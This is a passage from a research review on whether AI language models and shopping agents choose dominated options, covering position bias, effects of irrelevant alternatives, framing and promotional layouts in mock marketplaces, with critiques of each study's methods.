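Many models tend to choose a particular letter or position. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models gave the same letter almost every time. Buchanan and Foster therefore asked each question again with the portfolios swapped and calculated the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. If the log-odds are 3 in the original order and 1 after the swap, half the difference (1) measures the preference for the portfolio that was originally first, and half the sum (2) measures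 the preference for the letter A.

After this correction, all twelve models scored 1.000 on the questions in which one portfolio had a higher expected return and less risk. The seven open-weight models also scored 1.000 with two other wordings of the prompt. In 1,260 mirrored pairs of these questions, the seven models never chose the same position both times. They chose the same position in 14% of pairs when the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% when the portfolios were about equally attractive.

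Buchanan and Foster also asked four of the smaller models to explain their reasoning before choosing. This increased the position bias in all four and reversed its direction in one. The researchers did not report dominance scores for these runs, so the perfect scores apply only to immediate answers.

### What a perfect score means

A model can score 1.000 and still choose dominated portfolios, because it passes a question whenever it gives the better portfolio a higher probability than the worse one. A model with a 51 to 49 split passes, but at ordinary sampling settings it would choose the dominated portfolio almost half the time.

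Buchanan and Foster's estimates suggest that this matters for some models. They summarised each model's choices with two formulas:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

log-odds of A over B = κ(V for A − V for B)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, β measures dislike of risk, and κ measures how strongly the model responds to a difference in value. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, κ is 0.039 and β is 0.009. With the example portfolios above, the formulas give log-odds of about 0.4 in favor of the better portfolio, so this model would choose the dominated one about 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. Google's Gemma 4, with a κ of 1.48, would choose it about once in 400,000 runs. Both models score 1.000. The choice rates are rough because Buchanan and Foster fitted the formulas to questions without a dominated portfolio.

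There is also a problem with calling these portfolios dominated. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models "uniformly respect stochastic dominance", but a higher average and a lower standard deviation do not establish it. Consider these two lotteries:

| | Possible outcomes | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 25% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $25.00 | $43.30 |
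| Lottery 2 | 2% chance of $600, otherwise $10 | $21.80 | $82.60 |

Lottery 1 is better on both measures, but it does not stochastically dominate Lottery 2, because Lottery 2 always pays at least $10 and Lottery 1 does so only a quarter of the time. Someone who badly needs $10 should take Lottery 2.

Assuming that returns follow a normal distribution does not fix this, because the portfolio with the larger standard deviation always has a better chance of some very high return. The safer portfolio with the higher average dominates only in the second-order sense, and Buchanan and Foster note that someone who likes risk could rationally choose the other one. Their test therefore shows that the models prefer higher returns and lower risk, which is a reasonable default for an investor but still a matter of taste.

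The questions were also transparent, since a model only had to notice that 12 is more than 5 and 20 is less than 30. The fair comparison is with people's choices on transparent questions, where Birnbaum and Navarrete found a violation rate of 4% and Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found 18%. The results do not show whether these models would avoid the mistake that about 70% of people make with G+ and G−.

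### Adding a third portfolio

Dominated options can affect a choice even if nobody picks them. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio C that had a lower expected return and more risk than both A and B. Under the principle of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, adding C should not change the odds of choosing A over B. If the odds change by a factor of r, in either direction, the score for that question is 2/(1 + r), so a score of 1 means no change.

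The table shows each model's average score and its score for treating identical portfolios equally. A 1 on the second score means the model gives both letters the same probability.

| Model | Identical portfolios | Odds after adding C |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 0.763 |
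| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.122 |

On a single question, a score of 0.122 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even split between A and B into 94 to 6. A score of 0.920 corresponds to a much smaller change, from an even split to 54 to 46.

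Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position also makes models sensitive to a third option. They describe the link between the two scores as strong, but across the twelve models in the table the correlation is only about 0.24. The strength of a model's responses explains the ranking better, at least among the open-weight models. Ordering those seven from lowest κ to highest almost matches their order from best score to worst, with only two neighbours swapped. A model that responds weakly to everything also responds weakly to C, so Llama 3.1 (8B) may have come first partly because it barely distinguished between portfolios.

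A training experiment supports this explanation. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a chosen attitude to risk, and it did so accurately on new questions. They made three versions that differed only in their target for κ. After C was added, the version with a target of 1 scored 0.948, the one with 2 scored 0.857, and the one with 4 scored 0.496. All three still scored 1.000 on dominance.

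A model that strongly prefers A will usually still choose A after C appears, even if the odds change. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested how often the choice changes in Jev, a model that assigned labels to customers' messages. Every added label changed the odds, but Jev's top choice changed in only 5–6% of cases when the new label was unrelated to the others or similar to one of them, and in 15% when it was a near copy. For messages that were hard to classify, these rates rose to 14–16% and 31%. The added labels were not dominated options, so the figures are only a rough guide to what happens with portfolios.

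### Reasoning and emotion

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models from several families, including Qwen 3 and Olmo 3, on four axioms of expected utility theory:

- *Completeness*: the model should give a definite answer, and the same one when the options change places.
- *Transitivity*: its choices among three options should not go in a circle.
- *Continuity*: offered a sure $20 or a lottery that pays either $30 or $10, it should switch to the lottery once, and only once, as the chance of $30 rises.
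- *Independence*: mixing the same third lottery into both options should not reverse its preference.

Models with reasoning switched on followed the axioms more consistently than models without it, across model families and sizes. Some questions contained a dominated option. In one, both lotteries had a 33% chance of $10, but one paid $30 the rest of the time and the other paid $20. In the continuity test, one version of the lottery had a 0% chance of $30, so the choice was between a sure $10 and a sure $20. The scores combine these questions with others, so they don't show how often models chose a dominated option.

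Tak and colleagues also tried to give the models emotions. They either told a model to pretend to feel an emotion, such as fear, or added a pattern associated with that emotion to its internal activity. Both methods lowered the overall scores modestly, and stronger versions lowered them more. The effect on particular choices could be much larger. A small Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters almost never gambled when told to feel fear, but when told to feel anger it gambled even if the sure amount was more than the gamble's average payout.

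One of its answers shows how a prompt can lead a reasoning model to choose a plainly dominated option even when its arithmetic is correct. The model had to say which of two actions was morally better. The first would save one life for certain, and the second had a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The second saves at least two more lives whatever happens. Told to pretend to feel fear, the model correctly calculated that the second action would save 3.5 lives on average, but it reasoned that a frightened person would want certainty and chose to save one life. With the anger prompt, it chose the better action. This is a single example, and the model was playing the part it had been given.

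### Arithmetic without recognising dominance

A model that correctly computes the average payout of each lottery and always picks the higher one can never choose a stochastically dominated lottery. To see why, list all the amounts that either lottery can pay, from the lowest, z₁, to the highest, z_M. Let S_i be the chance of getting z_i or more, the quantity that Seror also uses to define stochastic dominance. The average payout is then:

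z₁ + (z₂ − z₁)S₂ + (z₃ − z₂)S₃ + … + (z_M − z_{M−1})S_M

The player always gets at least z₁, and gets each further step up with the corresponding chance. A lottery that dominates another has at least as high a chance at every step and a higher chance at one or more, so its average payoff must be higher.

G+ has an expected value 40 cents higher than G−. It has a 5-point better chance of paying $14 instead of $12, which is worth 10 cents, and a 5-point better chance of paying $96 instead of $90, which is worth 30 cents.

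A model can therefore pass every dominance test without detecting that one lottery dominates the other. To find out whether it is only comparing averages, a tester could replace G− with a sure $87.30. G+'s average is still 40 cents higher, but G+ no longer dominates the alternative, because it has a 10% chance of paying $14 or less. A model that only compares averages would choose G+ both times, so a model that chooses G+ over G− but the sure $87.30 over G+ is not only comparing averages.

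Many reasoning models seem to choose mainly by average payoff. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal chooser who always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff. For leading models not built for reasoning, the correlations were below 0.5. The match was weaker when the prompt listed past payoffs instead of stating the probabilities, though only slightly for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

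*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how seven newer models chose between a gamble and a sure amount. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lower average payoff in the one condition that all seven faced.

| Model | Refused a gamble with the higher average | Took a gamble with the lower average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
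| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.1% | 53.6% |

Refusing a gamble with a higher average can be sensible caution, so these choices are not dominance violations. But they show how closely each model follows the averaging rule, which would prevent such violations. GPT-5 nano follows it almost perfectly, while GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles with lower averages. Even a model that tries to follow the rule could fail on G+ and G− if it only estimates the averages, because 40 cents is less than half a percent of either average.

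### Opaque choices

A limited search found no published experiment that gave current AI models gambles in both coalesced and split form, or any similar pair with hidden dominance, apart from the shopping tests and the eight dominance checks in a preference-reversal experiment, which are discussed later. This report therefore has no violation rate for AI models to compare with the 70% for people.

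*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) is the closest match. It tested two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, using two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. The models were told that the currencies had the same value. In one version, they were also told that people preferred Tenits, for instance choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The lottery always pays 10 units of the same value, so it dominates a sure 8 or a sure 5, even though it looks risky.

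In 17% of runs, the models took a sure amount of 5 in the currency people preferred but not in the other currency. The preference they had read about cannot justify this for anyone who chooses by average value. The lottery's even chance of 10 Tenits is already worth 5 Tenits on average, so a sure 5 Tenits would be better only if Tanas were worth less than nothing.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then changed the examples so that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would do the same, so these choices don't show that people preferred Tenits. The models favoured whichever currency people had chosen, about as strongly as before. GPT-4o's written answers always treated these choices as a sign that people preferred that currency.

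The remark about other people's choices clearly influenced the models, but the experiment did not test whether the form of the lottery also influenced them. Testing this would require a second group of runs with the same remark and a plain choice between 10 units and 5. If the models chose the 5 units less often in those runs, the difference would be a framing gap.

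## Do AI agents choose dominated options when they shop or act for someone?

AI agents sometimes choose dominated options, even when the better option is visible. In shopping tests, models from 2024 and 2025 often missed a listing that was slightly cheaper or better rated than seven otherwise identical ones. Models from 2026 can usually find the best product in a neutral shop, but they often buy a worse one when the shop puts other products first.

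### Eight listings, one of them better

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES. An AI agent gets a screenshot of eight listings in two rows of four and puts one in the cart. The prompt asks it to find a good stapler, washing machine or other product for a typical person, and to explain its reasoning before choosing.

In the dominance tests, the eight listings were identical except that one had a lower price or a higher rating, and its position varied randomly. A model that chose at random would miss the better listing 87.5% of the time. The table shows how often each model missed it.

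| Model | 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

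The study's introduction gives 16% for GPT-4.1 on ratings, but the detailed results give 15.1%. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and none used a reasoning setting.

Newer models usually did better, though Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the higher-rated product four times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models did much better when the prompt told them what to look for. GPT-4o always found the one product that fitted a stated budget, colour or brand.

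Larger price differences also reduced failures, but each failure cost more. Claude Sonnet 3.5 would have overpaid by an average of about 0.6% in the 1% test and about 3% in the 10% test.

When all eight prices differed, with a standard deviation of 30 cents, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest listing 12.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 8.3% of the time. Both did worse than when a single listing was 1% cheaper. The cheapest listing was only about 17 cents below the next one on average, which is a trivial saving on a washing machine. When the standard deviation was 20% of the average price, the failure rate fell to 0.8% for GPT-4.1 and 4.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

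### Distrust or inattention?

Passing over a discount can be reasonable, because a buyer may take a low price as a sign of poor quality or suspect that something is wrong with the listing. The models sometimes explained their choices in similar ways, attributing the lower price to a display error or an outdated listing, or preferring what they called the standard price.

But distrust was probably not the main cause, because failures mostly fell as the discount grew, and distrust should have made them rise. In other explanations, the models treated all eight products as identical, especially when the discount was only 1%. Sometimes they identified the best listing and then chose another without giving a reason.

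A simpler test also suggests inattention, or difficulty reading small differences from a screenshot. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) used text to describe two products that differed only in price. Each product came first equally often. The table shows how often models recommended the more expensive one.

| Model | 2% more expensive | 10% more expensive | 30% more expensive |
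|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 24% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 35% | 19% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 50% | 50% | 44% |

GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes in this test than in ACES. If it treated low prices as suspect, it should have done so in both tests. The comparison is rough because the prompts and number of products also differed.

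When two listings offer the same product on the same terms, the cheaper one statewise dominates the other. A test in which only the ratings differ is less strict, because an average rating of 4.6 is slightly better evidence of quality than 4.5 but does not guarantee that this buyer will prefer the product. Choosing the lower-rated listing is then hard to defend, but it is not a dominated choice in the same sense.

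The ACES results also don't show that framing caused the failures, because the published rates are averages over all positions. A framing gap would be the difference between the failure rate when the better listing was in the top row and the rate when it was in the bottom row.

### The effect of position

Allouah and colleagues measured position bias in a separate experiment with eight different products on each page. They shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and labels, then estimated how much each feature affected the choice. If all eight products were equally attractive, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time. It would be at least five times as likely to choose that product if it were second or third in the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third and fourth.

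They then told the models to ignore position. The table shows the odds that a model chose a product in the top row, divided by the odds that it chose the same product in the bottom row. A value of 1 means the row made no difference.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Ignore position | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Ignore position; the user is price sensitive | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

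Telling the models to ignore position helped only a little. Adding that the user cared about price helped more, probably because it gave them a clearer basis for choosing.

The bias persisted when the models received the products as a plain data list, so it did not come from reading a picture of the page either. With the list, Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing a product were 7.5 times as high when the product came first as when it came last. They were still 7 times as high when the prompt included an instruction to ignore position. Model updates can also change the bias. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top row.

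Position bias in this experiment didn't necessarily lead to dominated choices, because the products differed in many ways. Taken literally, the estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would accept roughly double the price for a product in the top row. They also imply that it would fail to choose the cheaper of eight otherwise identical listings about 87% of the time when the discount was 1%, but it actually failed 0.5% of the time. When one listing was rated 0.1 higher, the implied failure rate was about 82%, and the actual rate was 28.7%.

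The gap suggests that the model weighs position against price differently when one listing is plainly better. Tversky and Kahneman also treat dominance that people notice as a separate case in their account of human choice.

Some models choose a dominated option just because it is listed first. Buecheler and colleagues measured how much more the first of two identical products could cost before a model chose it only half the time. The difference was 1.0% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet and 14% for GPT-4o mini. Nova Micro and the small Llama model still favoured the first product when it cost 80% more.

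With a price difference of 10%, GPT-4o mini chose the more expensive product 35% of the time overall, but at least half the time when that product came first. These figures imply that it chose the more expensive product at most 20% of the time when it came second, a framing gap of at least 30 percentage points.

### Endorsements and sales claims

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how agents respond to claims that sellers might add to a page (*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*). Their software, ABxLab, changes a web page before the agent reads it. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. In some runs, one page had an extra sentence, or *nudge*, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a statement that the review site Wirecutter had named the product a top pick.

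The experiment covered 17 models and 50 pairs of products. Thirty people also made 50 choices each. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance of choosing a product. The last column comes from a version in which both products had the same rating and price.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Nudged, same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
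| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents were much more biased than people, but they count attention to price and ratings as a bias, and a good shopping agent should consider both. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would score close to zero in every column and so look nearly unbiased. The agents' response to product order is stronger evidence against them. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought the product it saw first, and price and rating had almost no effect on its choice.

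The experiment did not isolate dominated choices. Each pair consisted of two different products, so a buyer could reasonably prefer the more expensive one even if its rating was no higher. In the condition closest to a dominated choice, the products had the same rating but different prices. A nudge there added 43.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 21.7 for GPT-5, but the published results do not separate the cases where the nudged product cost more. Some nudges also gave the agent a good reason to choose the product. An expert recommendation is evidence of quality, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" changes what the buyer receives.

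Rewording facts the agent already has avoids this difficulty. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category, using only features the product had. Sales to the three shopping models rose significantly in 6 of 24 cases. The largest increase with GPT-4.1 as the buyer was 21.8 percentage points, for a mousepad. The products again differed, so the mousepad was not necessarily the worse choice.

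Buecheler and colleagues came closer to showing that framing can make an agent choose a dominated option. They compared pairs of headphones with the same specifications, rating and number of reviews but different names. One description ended with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". They then raised the price of the product with the favourable wording. GPT-4o chose that product more often than not until it cost about 22% more (about $29 on a $130 pair). With coffee machines, GPT-4o still favoured the product with that wording when it cost 26% more, the largest difference they tested.

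A preference for one product name doesn't explain the result, because each product had the favourable wording equally often and such a preference would have moved the rate towards 50%. Insensitivity to price doesn't explain it either, because without the added sentences, GPT-4o almost never chose the more expensive of two identical products.

The effect varied widely between models. The premium was 7.6% for Claude Sonnet and 1.6% for GPT-4o mini. The wording had no measurable effect on Llama 3.3 (70B) or on Jev, the decision model from the earlier test of added labels. GPT-4o's premium ranged from 14% to 19% across four versions of the instructions, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size. The exact size is also based on only six pairs of headphones.

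### Shops that promote worse products

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on complete purchases in nine mock marketplaces. Each request gave some requirements, such as a maximum price, and some preferences, such as the lightest laptop with the longest battery life. Only one product met every requirement and was best on every preference, so any other product that met the requirements was dominated on the buyer's stated criteria. In ACES, by contrast, the buyer may not have wanted the cheapest product.

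Each marketplace had a neutral version and one that promoted other products, chosen at random. The promotions changed the order of the listings, their labels and when charges appeared, but every fact was accurate and available before purchase. Across five models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the promotional version. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, did best, but its rate fell from 91.0% to 53.8% at a low reasoning setting.

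Li and colleagues then tested that model in the general retail shop with one kind of promotion at a time, for 60 purchases each.

| Promotion | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Sponsored listings near the top | 63.3% |
| Search order that favours other products | 75.0% |
| Part of the price appears only later | 83.3% |
| Extras or upgrades already selected | 90.0% |
| Discount labels and highlighted features | 93.3% |
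| Extra steps to reach other products | 95.0% |
| Badges and prominent reviews | 96.7% |
| Low-stock and popularity claims | 98.3% |
| All eight | 51.7% |

Placement did far more harm than persuasive wording. The low-stock and popularity claims reduced good purchases by only one in 60. Similar claims had strong effects in the other experiments, but those experiments used older models and gave them much less reason to prefer either product.

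Placement works partly by limiting what the agent sees. In a harder version with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol at a high reasoning setting bought the best product 90% of the time in the neutral shop. In the other shop, it never did so in 50 attempts, and it stopped on the first page each time. The agent was like the students in Hsee's experiment who saw only one set of dinnerware, except that it could have kept looking or used the shop's filters. This is a failure of search, which can happen even when a model is good at comparing the products it has seen.

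Agents that see the products can still choose an inferior one. Before Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored position, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, they opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48.

The delayed prices most closely match the kettle example at the start of this report. The search results showed the price of a basic version, and only the product page showed the price of the version the buyer needed. GPT-5.6 Terra, another version of the model, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 attempts, and it was always the one with the delayed price. In a separate review of failed purchases, Li and colleagues found 23 cases where an agent located the best product but rejected it after misreading or forgetting a fact. Most often, the agent confused the list price with the full price.

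More capable models were less affected by the promotions. With all eight promotions in place, GPT-5 and the older models never bought the best product in the retail shop, while GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 90% of the time at its high reasoning setting. This improvement can disappear in the harder version, where there are more products to search. A limited search found no shopping tests of models released after July 2026.

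The test always promoted products other than the best one, whereas a real shop may promote a product that suits the buyer well. The 17.3% figure therefore does not estimate how often agents fail in real shops.

### Decisions outside shopping

Mistakes in insurance, lending, hiring or medicine could do more harm than a bad purchase, but shopping results are only indirect evidence about such mistakes. Li and colleagues name financial services and hiring as areas for future tests. The discussion below of what helps agents avoid dominated choices covers auctions and school admissions, where some strategies are provably dominated.

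*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with a conventional algorithm on how well their choices matched the profiles of particular decision makers. All three did about equally well, and GPT-4's accuracy was 0.892. But matching a decision maker does not guarantee avoiding dominated plans, because many employees choose dominated health plans themselves, and an agent that copied such an employee perfectly would choose one too.

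## How far do equivalent descriptions change what AI models choose?

AI models often choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In one experiment, a change of wording shifted six models' choices by 27 to 79 percentage points. In another, it raised the share of answers favouring one option from 4% to 69% across 82 models. Most of these experiments had no dominated option, so no single answer in them was a mistake. But a model whose choices depend on the wording can end up with a dominated total over two decisions. The framing gap measures how strongly a model tends to do this.

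### Saved or lost

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models four problems, each with 600 units at risk: people in a disease outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, municipal equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saved a third of the units for certain, while the risky option saved either all of them or none. The risky option's chance of success was 1 in 3 in two of the problems, so both options saved the same number on average, and between 10% and 50% in the other two.

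Every problem had a gain wording and a loss wording. For the outbreak, the safe option was either "200 people are saved for certain" or "400 people will die for certain". Each model saw every version 30 times, in separate sessions, and answered with a single letter. In some sessions, the models could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards before answering. The cards described aspects of the options such as cost, timing and the worst case.

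| Model | Chose safe, gain wording, no cards | Chose safe, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
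| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

All six models chose the gamble more often when the wording was about losses, as people usually do. The gap between the two wordings was smaller with cards in 17 of 18 cases, but it is hard to say why. Most of the details the cards added counted against the gamble, and the models usually opened the card about the worst case. Because they already chose the safe option almost every time under the gain wording, a general push towards safety could raise the rate of safe choices only under the loss wording, which would narrow the gap even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost. The models answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them, which may also have affected the gap. The gap grew by 30 points for GPT-4o mini and by 8 for Qwen3 between the two-card and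 four-card limits, where the format stayed the same.

The two wordings may not be quite equivalent. "200 people are saved" leaves the reader to infer what happens to the other 400, whereas the loss wording states it. This may matter most for the outbreak problem, which accounted for nearly all of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o once they had cards. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 66 of 90 runs when the outbreak problem mentioned deaths, and in at least 89 of 90 runs of every other version. The models may also have recognised the outbreak problem, which closely resembles a famous experiment. DeKay found in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026) that incomplete descriptions do not explain the whole effect in people.

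The exact sentences also matter. Two paraphrases of each original problem kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording, but without cards, the gap still differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A gap measured with a single pair of sentences is therefore only a rough guide to how a model behaves.

### Advice that can be uncertain

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice in 240 situations, such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, whereas a model that must answer A or B cannot say that it is unsure. One version of each question gave the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, and another gave the chance of not getting it, in this case 40%.

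The answer differed between the two versions in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change, in 1,301 comparisons, was from "uncertain" when the question gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. In another 681, the answer changed from "yes" to "uncertain".

Random variation accounts for only a small part of this. In another test of three models, answers to the same version differed 7% of the time, compared with 34% for answers to different versions. When the prompt gave both probabilities side by side, the share of answers that differed fell to 6.7%, about the level of random variation.

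The wording therefore changed how often these models gave a definite answer, but it rarely reversed their advice. The harm depends on what happens after a model answers "uncertain". A person may look for more information, while an agent may fall back on a default action.

### A vote between A and B

The experiment with the most models is a vote with lives at stake. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave two versions of the vote to 82 models from 11 families, 20 times each. In the individual version, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than 50% of people choose B. In the collective version, those who chose B die if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B.

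The models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the individual version and 68.8% with the collective version, a framing gap of 64.5 points. Refusals and unclear answers made up 6% of the first set of runs and 10% of the second. Without them, the figures are 4.5% and 76.5%.

Whether this is a true framing gap depends on whether the versions are equivalent. For the voter's own survival, they nearly are:

| | Less than half choose B | Exactly half choose B | More than half choose B |
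|---|---|---|---|
| Voter chooses A | Survives | Survives (individual version); not stated (collective version) | Survives |
| Voter chooses B | Dies | Survives by implication (individual version); not stated (collective version) | Survives |

In their own check, Wang and Zhang count an exact tie as a win for B in both versions, although the collective version does not specify what happens in a tie. A tie among all living people is so unlikely that it should not affect anyone's choice. The collective version also omits the individual version's rule that everyone must choose. If people could abstain, A and B could both fall short of half, and the collective version does not cover that case either.

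The versions differ more in what they make explicit about other people. The collective version states that everyone survives if B wins. Readers of the individual version have to infer this from the rule being the same for everyone. Most readers would probably agree, on reflection, that the two versions describe the same vote, and such agreement is Tversky and Kahneman's test for equivalence. But the collective version draws attention to everyone else's survival, which may be why more models chose B.

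Whether B is dominated depends on what the voter cares about. Someone who cares only about surviving does at least as well with A whatever the others do, and better if B falls short of a majority, so A statewise dominates B. By that standard, the models chose a dominated option 68.8% of the time under one wording and 4.3% under the other. But B is not dominated for someone who also cares about others, because she can choose it to help it reach a majority. The models were asked what they would choose if they were "a living person", but not told what that person cares about. The result is good evidence of a framing gap, but it counts as a dominance violation only under an assumption about the voter's aims.

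The gap varied widely between families. Mistral's three models never chose B in the individual version and always did in the collective one. Anthropic's 14 Claude models refused or gave an unclear answer in more than a quarter of runs, but otherwise always chose A in the individual version and B in the collective one. DeepSeek's three models chose B 25% of the time in the individual version and 35% in the collective one, which is not a significant difference.

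Answers with visible reasoning showed a much smaller gap. They favoured B 0.3% of the time in the individual version and 25.4% in the collective version, compared with 5.4% and 81.1% for the other answers. This comparison sorts answers after the fact, so the two groups may contain different models. It therefore only suggests that reasoning reduces the gap.

The experiment covered many models but used only one pair of prompts, and at a temperature of 0.1 the 20 runs of a model are often nearly identical. The dilemma had also circulated on Reddit since 2023, with red and blue buttons in place of A and B, according to *Red Button or Blue Button Question* (2026), so some models' training data may have included it.

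### Are reasoning models immune?

Ge and colleagues, who tested models on choices between gambles, concluded that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models are highly sensitive to it. The order of the options and requests for an explanation also affected the conversational models more than the reasoning models. Comparisons between related open-weight models, such as the instruction-following and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5 (7B), suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of this difference.

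However, the framing test did not use equivalent descriptions. The loss version added the word "lose" to the same amounts, so in one pair, a choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500 became one between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a sure loss of 3,500. Gaining an amount and losing it are different outcomes, so a chooser can treat the two versions differently without violating invariance.

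The scoring makes the result harder still to interpret. If p is how often a chooser takes the gamble with gains and q is how often with losses, the consistency score for that pair is 1 − |p − (1 − q)|. It is highest when the chooser switches between the versions:

| Chooser | With gains | With losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher average | Gamble | Sure loss | 1 |
| Avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses | Sure gain | Gamble | 1 |
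| Always avoids risk | Sure gain | Sure loss | 0 |

A chooser who follows the usual human pattern therefore gets a perfect score, and a consistently cautious one gets zero. This may be why people appeared much less sensitive to framing than conversational models did in the experiment, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues.

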